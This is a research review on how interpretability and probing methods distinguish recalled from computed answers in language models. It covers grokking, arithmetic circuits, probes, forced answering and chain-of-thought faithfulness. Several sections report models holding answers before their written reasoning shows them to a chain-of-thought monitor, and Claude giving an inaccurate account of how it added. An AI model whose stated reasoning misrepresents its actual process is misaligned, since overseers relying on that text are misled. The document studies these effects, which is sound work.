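Giving a remembered answer to a question it doesn't fit is good evidence of recall, but a correct answer could usually have been either recalled or computed. To find out how a model produced a correct answer, researchers can examine the numbers inside the network and change some of them to see which ones the answer depends on. This works best on small networks that do only one task.

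### A network that memorizes first

Addition modulo 113 gives the remainder when a sum is divided by 113, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The model soon got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, so it had evidently memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too, a late improvement known as grokking.

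Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what method the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles, and it does this on several circles at once. Leaving out small differences in weight, its score for a possible answer c is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around a circle. The main network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer, every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 38 scores about −2. With only one circle, some wrong answer would always score 0.998 against 1 for the correct one, so the network needs several circles to make the correct answer stand out.

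Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The network never saw 70% of the pairs in training, so it counts as computing its answers under the working test.

The network changed more gradually than its scores did. It formed the circular method while still relying on stored answers, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped only when training removed those answers. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the stored answers acted as noise that hampered the general method. Their removal depended on weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training and so works against a solution that needs many large ones. The network never grokked without such pressure.

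This reverses the order in Logan's theory. His participants could already count, and with practice they began to remember the answers. The network started without a procedure, so at first it could reduce its errors only by storing answers. Anderson's students are a closer parallel, since they started from memorized examples and developed a procedure later.

Large language models may not learn in the same order as the small network. The small network trained on the same set of about 3,800 pairs thousands of times, whereas a large model sees most of its training text only a few times. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even on modular addition, networks can learn different methods if researchers change the training settings.

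### A bag of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four large models do simple arithmetic without writing any steps. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with its output for a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. They then did the same with single neurons, the units within a layer that each respond to some pattern in the input. In the second half of Llama 3 8B's layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to do the arithmetic correctly.

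Most of these neurons seemed to follow simple rules. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. Together, such rules can single out an answer that none of them could identify alone. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another results ending in 8, and a third results from 140 to 165. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, fits all three. In the model, each neuron only slightly changes the scores of possible answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

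An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, the model's accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching rules than those it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer less support.

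Versions of Pythia-6.9B saved throughout its training showed no switch like grokking. The rules built up gradually, and they already accounted for most of the model's success in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. However, that version came after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, so the model could still have memorized answers before then.

The experiments are good evidence that these neurons matter, but the rules are partly an interpretation. The researchers identified the types of rule by eye, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the two overlapped by more than 60%. A more orderly method might look like a bag of rules to someone who examines it one neuron at a time. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotating it, much as Nanda's network added angles.

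### Adding six to August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that add numbers both in ordinary sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains how the model adds. The model represents a number by its remainders after division by several different numbers, each remainder on its own circle. Divided by 2, 5 and 10, the number 6 leaves remainders of 0, 1 and 6, and 8 leaves 0, 3 and 8. Adding the remainders on each circle gives 0, 4 and 4. The last is 4 because 6 + 8 is 14, which wraps around past 10. These remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and circles for larger divisors narrow the choice to 14.

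Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the hidden state from one problem into another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right. Copying from month questions into sums produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. A stored link from "six months after August" to "February" would not contain the number 14, so this is unusually direct evidence that the model computes the answer, even though the question probably occurs in the training data.

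The method often fails on larger sums. According to *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), the model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of all questions with sums up to 96. When it fails, it has often added correctly but cannot convert the sum to a month. For example, it doesn't answer June when asked for the month twenty months after October, but copying its hidden state into an ordinary addition problem can produce 30, which is 10 + 20. Feucht and colleagues tried this on questions the model had answered wrongly and recovered the correct sum in 63% of attempts.

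### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The researchers replaced parts of the model with an approximation that is easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, explains this method in detail. The researchers found two paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

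When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing it. Claude gave this account after it had answered, much as people in Rickard's experiments reported their strategy after a trial. The mistake in the account therefore doesn't show that a chain of thought written before an answer would be unfaithful.

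The model also uses the stored fact about 6 and 9 in problems that don't look like sums. One example is predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the fact about 6 and 9 with the one about 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The method captures only a fraction of what the model does, even for short prompts. It provides good evidence that the two paths contribute to the answer 95, but a stored answer to the whole sum could also contribute without appearing in the trace.

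### Looking for a switch between recall and reasoning

It takes hours of work to trace a single short prompt, so a general signal of recall would be much more useful. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They recorded the hidden state h at the end of each question, took its average for questions that call for reasoning and for questions that call for memory, and subtracted one from the other:

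r = mean h (reasoning questions) − mean h (memory questions)

Comparing hidden states on reasoning questions, including GSM8K, with those on memory questions, including a set about facts, gives a direction in the space of hidden states. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, needed. Questions whose hidden states lay further along the direction tended to get higher ratings, with rank correlations of 0.840 in Llama 3 8B and 0.752 in Mistral 7B.

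Hong and colleagues then pushed the hidden states along this direction as the models answered. On MMLU-Pro's reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 20.8% to 21.7% for Mistral 7B. On GSM8K, the four models gained between 0.8 and 4.1 points. Pushing the hidden states the opposite way generally helped with the memory questions.

However, the labels describe what a question seems to require, not how the model answered it. The examination problem whose answer is 385 would be labeled a reasoning question even if the model had memorized the answer. The direction could therefore separate mathematics problems from factual questions without indicating whether the model recalled its answer.

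More direct evidence comes from comparing GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which gives GSM8K problems new names and numbers. Pushing the models away from the reasoning side lowered their accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a slight push raised accuracy a little. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had been trained on GSM8K and partly relied on memory. This is plausible, but the new versions also tend to be harder for the models, and any disturbance may lower accuracy more on harder problems. One of the four models was OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so researchers could check whether the effect is limited to problems in that data.

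*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction sorted them with 99.75% accuracy. But a program that used only the words in the questions reached 96%, so the direction may largely reflect the difference in vocabulary.

Nabi also examined a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The direction that best separated the two groups had changed. Its cosine similarity to the original averaged 0.453 across the layers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The recalculated direction still sorted 99.5% of the questions correctly. Nabi tested each direction only on its own version of the model, so the old one might still have worked fairly well on the new version. Even so, developers who use such a direction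 to monitor a model should recalculate it after further training.

To find a signal of recall, researchers would have to give the same questions to models that had seen the answers and models that had not, then compare their hidden states. Because the wording would be identical, the subject of the questions could not explain a difference.

### Removing memorized text from the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorization in the weights instead. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply a model's prediction error, or loss, rises with a particular change to its weights.

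Suppose that one change to a model's weights raises the error by 1 unit on each of 1,000 texts, while another raises it by 50 units on a single text and does not affect the other 999. The first change raises the average error by 1 unit, and the second raises it by only 0.05. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected high average curvature for weights that support a widely used skill and low average curvature for weights that store a particular passage.

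They estimated the curvature for OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens, then removed low-curvature components from 3 of its 32 layers. Before the change, the model could continue almost all of a chosen set of memorized training passages word for word. Afterwards, it could continue only 3.4% of them. It kept most of its other abilities, but not equally:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
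|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic therefore declined even more than factual recall. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model calculated 20, 80 and 160 sheep and added them to get 260. The altered model wrote exactly the same steps but gave the total as 220.

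Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many sums, or that it may calculate with precise components that few other tasks use. Their results for facts show why the method cannot distinguish these explanations. The change barely affected accuracy on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the rarest kind, the names of companies' chief executives, fell by 78%. A model recalls both kinds, so low curvature seems to identify weights that the model rarely uses, whether they store answers or help to compute them. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 would also be useful for very few texts.

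Adding four-digit numbers would be a better test, because a model could have stored most sums of two-digit numbers but not most sums of four-digit ones. If removing the same weights reduced accuracy on four-digit sums as much as on two-digit sums, the weights must have been helping the model calculate.

The method also identifies memorization only in aggregate, not in individual answers. A related measure, loss curvature, has the same limitation in diffusion models, which generate images. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that curvature could show when a model was beginning to memorize its training data, but not how often it copied a given item.

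### If every step is a lookup

Claude uses a stored fact about 6 and 9 when it calculates 36 + 59, and Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons they studied as memorized rules. Rickard likewise treated each step of a person's calculation as an act of recall. If calculation is made of recall, it's not obvious that recall and calculation are different processes.

On one view, recall and computation differ only in degree. Some stored items help with many more problems than others. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A stored answer to 36 + 59 helps with one of them. The fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5 helps with 100, and the rule that two even numbers have an even sum helps with 2,500. No point on this scale separates recall from computation. Merullo and colleagues' results fit this view, since the tasks they tested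 form a range instead of two separate groups. Nikankin and colleagues also place the models' arithmetic "somewhere in the middle" between memorization and a robust algorithm.

We can instead apply the distinction to the whole problem, as with long multiplication on paper. The stored fact about 6 and 9 gives only the last digit of 36 + 59. If 59 becomes 58, the stored fact about 6 and 8 gives a last digit of 4, which combines with an estimate still near 92 to give 94. A stored answer of 95 to the original sum would not help with the new one.

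Anthropic gives an example in which recall supplies every step. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude identifies Texas and then recalls that its capital is Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". If the model had simply stored "Austin" as the answer to the whole question, changing the state would not have changed its answer, so it was combining two stored facts.

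The second view fits the addition example better because it correctly predicts what happens when part of the problem changes. But the first view helps explain how far an ability extends. Claude's estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum, or the nearest number with the correct last digit will be the wrong answer. If it estimated 36 + 59 as 101, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 105 instead of the true sum, 95.

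Other shortcuts for addition have similar limits. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models use only the next digit to predict whether to carry, which works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more than two. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network that could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare sums such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carry must pass through several columns. Both methods count as computation under the working test, but only for the sums they can handle.

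A stored answer and a calculation can both contribute to a model's response, so looking at the whole problem does not always show which process produced it. In Logan's and Rickard's theories, only one process produces the response, but in a transformer each component adds its output to the hidden state, so both can raise the score of the same answer. Suppose a stored answer adds 3 points to the score for 95, a calculation adds 4, and the best wrong answer has 2. If researchers remove only the stored answer, 95 still scores higher than the wrong answer, by 4 to 2. It also scores higher, by 3 to 2, if they remove only the calculation, so they might conclude that neither was needed.

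Nanda's network probably went through such a stage, when it had begun to use the circular method but still stored the training answers. It would then have both memorized a sum and been able to compute it, so its answer might have had no single cause. To detect this, researchers would have to remove the contributions of memory and computation separately and then together. They could do this in Nanda's network because they know which pairs it was trained on and which frequencies its method uses.

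## When does the answer first become available during a chain of thought?

In Logan's race model, someone may recall an answer halfway through counting to it. A language model might also have its answer before its written steps reach it, and keep writing. The remaining steps would then play no part in producing the answer. Researchers have three ways to find out how early in a chain of thought the answer is available.

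### Cutting, probing and reading along

In *forced answering*, researchers let a model write its whole chain of thought, then cut the text at some point. They add the marker that ends the model's thinking and a phrase such as "The final answer is", and record what the model writes next. For long chains, *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) repeats this at about 30 evenly spaced points. A cut before the first word shows what the model can answer with no chain of thought.

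Suppose cutting a chain of thought at seven successive points gives the answers C, C, B, C, D, D and D. The final answer, D, is available from the fifth cut onward. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found about three brief flips per chain, like the one to B here, on multiple-choice and numerical questions. They smooth these out by counting a change only if it lasts for several steps.

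A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from its hidden states. Researchers record the hidden states from many chains of thought and label each chain with the answer the model eventually gave, whether right or wrong. They train the probe to predict the label from the hidden states in part of each chain, then test it on new questions.

A *chain-of-thought monitor* is a second model that receives only the question and the text so far. It outputs the answer that the text has reached, or "can't tell". If forced answers and probes indicate D long before the monitor does, the reasoning model has information about its answer that it has not yet written down.

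### Early answers to easier questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used all three methods on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They call a chain of thought "performative" if it still reads like step-by-step reasoning after the model has become confident in its answer. They tested the models on four-option questions from a corrected version of MMLU and from the harder GPQA-Diamond.

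The probes were trained on MMLU and tested on 528 other MMLU questions and 157 from GPQA-Diamond. Probes that used only one token's hidden state did little better than chance. The successful probes took a weighted average over all the tokens so far, with weights learned in training. The monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On MMLU, probes and forced answers often gave the final answer from the start, while the monitor could identify it only later. For example, one question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe was more than 90% confident of R1's final answer before R1 wrote any of this, and its confidence did not change. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

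To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the methods improved along the chain. Suppose that the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% while the monitor's rises from 30% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.7, so the gap is 0.5. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, took the difference between the slopes in every twentieth of the chain, and averaged the results:

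| | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that the text and the hidden states gained information about the answer at the same rate, even if one always held more than the other. For example, a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. The contrast between the two tests is much weaker for GPT-OSS-120B than for R1.

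Probes could decode the answer earlier in larger models. On MMLU, the probe for the full R1 quickly reached high accuracy. The probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. Results for three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters fell in between and hardly differed from one another. Boppana and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models store more knowledge in their weights. But the four smaller models also learned to reason by imitating R1, so they differ from it in more than size.

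The researchers also asked whether R1 was really uncertain when it wrote things like "wait". In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Gemini marked the steps in which R1 backtracked, had a sudden realization or reconsidered. These made up 2.0% of the steps in the highly confident responses and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps reflect genuine uncertainty, and write in their summary that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. But a rate about twice as high is weaker evidence than "almost exclusively" suggests. Hard questions could also cause both low confidence and more reconsidering.

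Sometimes the text and the probe did change together. In a question about printing part of a list in Python, the probe first favoured the answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Over many responses, though, the timing was inconsistent. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe as at other times, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS-120B, the reconsideration in the text tended to come before the shift in the probe.

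The probes can also reduce computation. Stopping R1 once the probe is 95% confident saves 68% of the tokens on MMLU and keeps 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saves half of the tokens and also keeps 97% of the accuracy. The paper's headline figures are savings of 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, presumably at other thresholds.

Boppana and colleagues say answers appear early on MMLU because its questions mainly require recall, whereas GPQA-Diamond questions require several steps of reasoning. They did not test this explanation. MMLU questions are also easier, and a model could work out the answer to an easy question before it writes anything.

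### A probe may read the next word

A model often names several possible answers in its chain of thought before it settles on one. Just before it names each answer, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write that answer. A probe could detect this information even if the model had not yet settled on an answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two possibilities in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial reasoning problems with several named candidates and asked it to write out its reasoning. In 353 correct responses, the model named a wrong candidate before the right one. They trained two probes at the token just before that wrong name, one to predict the name about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

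The probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 86.7% for the next name and 24.0% for the final answer.

A probe could read the final answer from Qwen3.5-4B only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe identified it 18.2% of the time, which is about chance. Accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. The peak reflects that the model was about to write a name, so it isn't evidence that the model had just decided on its answer.

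Han and colleagues tested how sensitive their probe was by adding an artificial signal for the right answer to the hidden states. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%, so the probe could have detected a fairly weak signal of that kind. The model may still represent its answer in some other form, so the low score for the final answer doesn't prove that the hidden state contained no information about it.

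In an exploratory experiment, researchers replaced the model's hidden state just before one name with its hidden state just before another. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. The name a model is about to write can therefore have very little effect on its final answer.

Han and colleagues also found a case where the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned. They tested Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode on, on 467 MMLU questions, this time using a probe like Boppana's, which takes in the whole chain so far. They compared each probe with a baseline that always guessed the most common letter. At points where the next option mentioned was not the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, and the probe for the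 next option beat its own by 23.0.

A probe could predict the model's final answer before the model had mentioned any option, scoring 40.2 points above the baseline. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. The probe was therefore detecting the model's choice rather than solving the questions itself.

This counterexample supports Boppana and colleagues' results on MMLU, because it uses similar questions and a similar probe. But the model, task, probe and positions all differed from those in the first experiment, so Han and colleagues can't tell which difference reversed the result. They tried to find out by testing two models on both tasks, but some probes did not train properly. According to Han and colleagues' summary, *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that precise answers became readable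 only one or two steps before the end.

Like a trained lens, a probe can read information that the model does not use. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that probes could read the carries in an addition from the hidden states of Olmo 3 7B, even at the end of the prompt. Dalton then swapped parts of the hidden states between problems with opposite carries, which should have changed one digit of the answer. In the fully trained model, one swapping method produced the expected sum for 12.5% of 64 pairs of problems, and another never did. The model may represent carries in a way that these methods could not change, or the probes may have computed the carries from the digits.

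Removing a signal also doesn't always show when the model settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction for the answer's token from the hidden states, which changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. This shows that the direction matters, but removing it may only prevent the model from writing that token, regardless of when it settled on the answer.

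### Points of commitment

Forced answering is less exposed to the next-word problem, because the model has to give a final answer instead of continuing its sentence. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used it after every sentence of a chain. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence i, the gain from that sentence is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They call the sentence with the largest gain in confidence the *commitment boundary*. If the model's confidence is 0.20 with no chain and 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after each of the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, which raises confidence by 0.60.

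In 3,119 chains by GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the largest gain in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that the model tends to commit suddenly. The boundary's definition alone doesn't show this, because every chain has a largest gain even if confidence rises gradually. The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Across four tests, a Gemma 4 model reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

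Scalena and colleagues then altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to contest problems by up to 5. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the forced answer stayed the same 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. They conclude that the later text has little effect on the answer. But the design of the comparison favours this conclusion. In the first case they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model could not use later text to recover, while in the second the original calculation was still intact.

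Their sample also leaves out the chains that matter most for detecting item recall. They wanted to study chains that helped, so they excluded every problem the model answered correctly with no chain of thought. A model that had stored an answer would usually have given it without a chain.

Datta and colleagues kept such cases. In Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed during the chain for only 32% of questions, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. The 32% is an average over four tasks. In one of them, choosing a software tool from a list, the answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, about half of the answers never changed.

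A model can also settle early on a wrong answer. In *Concise-9B* (2026), when a reasoning model's final answer was wrong, it wrote 59% of its thinking after that answer had stopped changing, compared with about two-thirds when the answer was right. The model can't have recalled the correct answer when it settled on a wrong one, so an early answer may also be a guess that the model never revises.

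Forced answers depend on the chain's content. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut chains by five models into tenths. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the models got 40% to 50% right with no chain and 61% to 79% with the full chain. On both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a model's own full chain raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points. A chain of the same length from another question changed accuracy by −18 to +3 points, so the gain does not come from length or style. The same words in random order helped slightly.

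They also found that the way researchers ask for an answer can distort it. Qwen3-8B often put its answers in a mathematical box, a format the test was not designed to handle. This biased its forced answers toward A, and its measured accuracy fell when it received the last tenth of its own chain.

How far into a chain an answer appears also depends on how much the model writes. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) therefore compared chains at the same number of tokens. It compared GPT-OSS models' finished low- or medium-effort chains with high-effort chains for the same questions, cut to the same length. Answers from the finished chains were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than those forced from the cut chains. At a fixed cut of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions where the lower-effort chain had already finished and the high-effort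 one had not. When both chains were unfinished, neither was reliably better. The same model can therefore reach its answer after different amounts of text, depending on its effort setting. Carlon and colleagues stress that a forced answer shows which answer is available at the cut, not when the model decided.

### Recalled or silently computed?

Even a perfect measurement of when an answer becomes available would not show whether the model recalled or computed it. If a model has the answer to 6 × 7 before it writes anything, it may have recalled 42 or computed the product inside the network, as Claude does with the sum 36 + 59. A late answer is just as ambiguous, because a model reciting a stored solution may not have the answer until it reaches that point in the recitation.

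| How the model gets its answer | When the answer is available | After one number changes |
|---|---|---|
| Item recall | Before any steps | Old answer |
| Silent computation | Before any steps, or well before the text reaches it | Correct new answer |
| Solution recall | When the recited steps reach it, or earlier | Old answer |
| Written computation | When the written steps reach it | Correct new answer |

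Timing separates answers that needed the written steps from answers that didn't. To tell recall from computation, researchers have to change the problem.

Current models can plausibly compute some answers without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without a chain of thought on 43 sets of tasks. It estimates that GPT-5.5 succeeds half of the time on tasks that take people about three minutes. Some of those successes may come from recall rather than computation.

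Forecasting gives a clearer case, because a model cannot have stored the outcome of an event that happened after its training. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model was forced to answer without a chain of thought, and its answer matched its usual one on 67% of test questions. On questions from the first quarter of 2026, the two matched 56% of the time. If these events came after the training data ended, the model must have formed its immediate forecasts from other knowledge. The chain of thought improved accuracy by only 1.9 points on questions like those it had trained on.

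In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied yes-or-no questions that seem to need a small inference the model doesn't write out. One asks whether it is plausible that "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up." A model can answer by combining two facts it recalls, that Mbappé plays football and that the phrase describes a football tackle. It could also have memorized the answer during training, since the questions come from a public test.

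Researchers trained probes on the last token before the chain of thought in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, where 0.5 is chance. This was 0.81 to 0.96 for sports, at least 0.98 for anachronisms and judgements of social behaviour, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. The chain of thought also tended to help most on logical deduction. For example, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

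Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction often reversed a model's answer, and more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. But Cox and colleagues pushed at every token the model wrote, so the push could have acted at the end of the chain, when the model gave its answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the state before the chain had already determined the answer. In a reasoning model, pushing in either direction rarely changed the answer.

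### Changing the question when there is no chain

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to resolve this ambiguity in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They tested three Qwen models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The questions were 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages, and translated problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

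They forced answers after different fractions of each chain and checked whether the correct answer already appeared in the text, where the model could have copied it. If a(r) is accuracy after a fraction r of the chain, and g(r) is the share of correct answers already written by then, their latent reasoning score is

score = ∫₀¹ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr

A model that was right 60% of the time at every cut, but had already written the answer in a quarter of those cases, would score 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 on the school problems in English and 0.30 on them in Swahili. On the exam problems in English, it scored 0.06.

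The correction for written answers matters a lot for some models. Nemotron-32B, trained with reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its chain and then kept checking it. It was more accurate than the other models at most cuts, but it scored only 0.11 on the English school problems.

In English, French and Chinese, the models solved about 20% of the school problems on a single try with no chain of thought. To test whether they had memorized the answers, Liu and colleagues took the problems each model had solved without a chain of thought in at least one of ten tries. They reworded each problem without changing its answer, and separately changed one number so that the answer should change. For example, changing three pages to four in the GSM8K problem about James's letters would change the answer from 624 to 832.

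Without a chain of thought, the largest model gave the old answer to 27% to 47% of the problems with a changed number, depending on the language. In English, it did so for 32% of them, and for 20% when it could write a new chain. Without a chain, the largest model correctly answered 76% to 91% of the reworded problems, depending on the language, and 81% in English, while the smallest model correctly answered 70% in English.

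Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized some answers but computed most of them. The old answer usually disappeared when a number changed, which is good evidence that recall isn't the only explanation. About 10% of the edits mistakenly left the correct answer unchanged, so the true share of recalled answers is probably lower than the results suggest. The researchers also counted the old answer if it appeared in any of ten tries, which makes a chance match more likely.

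The evidence for silent computation is weaker because the reported results show only how often the models repeated the old answer, not how often they gave the correct new one. A model that answered 800 to the altered problem about James would count as having responded to the change, although it had not computed the correct answer.

The results for reworded problems are also hard to interpret without rerunning the original problems. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, it will solve it at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. Some problems would therefore enter the sample through luck, and the model would fail about a third of these in another ten tries even with the same wording. Success on a reworded problem also doesn't rule out recall.

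A more precise version of the experiment would rerun the original problems and count correct answers to the altered ones, still without a chain of thought.

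## Does recalling the answer make the chain of thought unfaithful?

Even when researchers know that a model recalled its answer, they still have to decide what this says about its chain of thought. Someone who calls a chain of thought unfaithful may mean that it did not affect the answer, that it misdescribes how the model reached the answer, or that its steps are wrong. A chain can have one of these faults without the others, as some invented cases show:

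| What the model does | Did the text cause the answer? | Does it describe the process truly? | Are its steps valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls 385 and writes "I remember this problem. The answer is 385." | No | Yes | No steps to check |
| Recalls 385 and writes out a count of rectangles to match | No | No | Yes |
| Recites a stored solution, needing each line to recall the next | Yes | In part | Yes |
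| Multiplies 4,317 by 286 on the page, makes a slip and carries it into the total | Yes | Yes | No |

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a faithful chain of thought as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". By this definition, recalling the answer makes the chain of thought unfaithful only if the text presents the answer as derived.

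A recited solution is harder to classify. If the model could not have reached 385 without writing the earlier lines, those lines did lead to the answer. But a reader would take them as evidence that the model can solve such problems, when it may only be able to repeat this one solution.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to observe the model's reasoning, so they changed the text of its chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed too. The model had 175 billion parameters and was not a reasoning model. They tested it on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its chains of thought averaged only four sentences.

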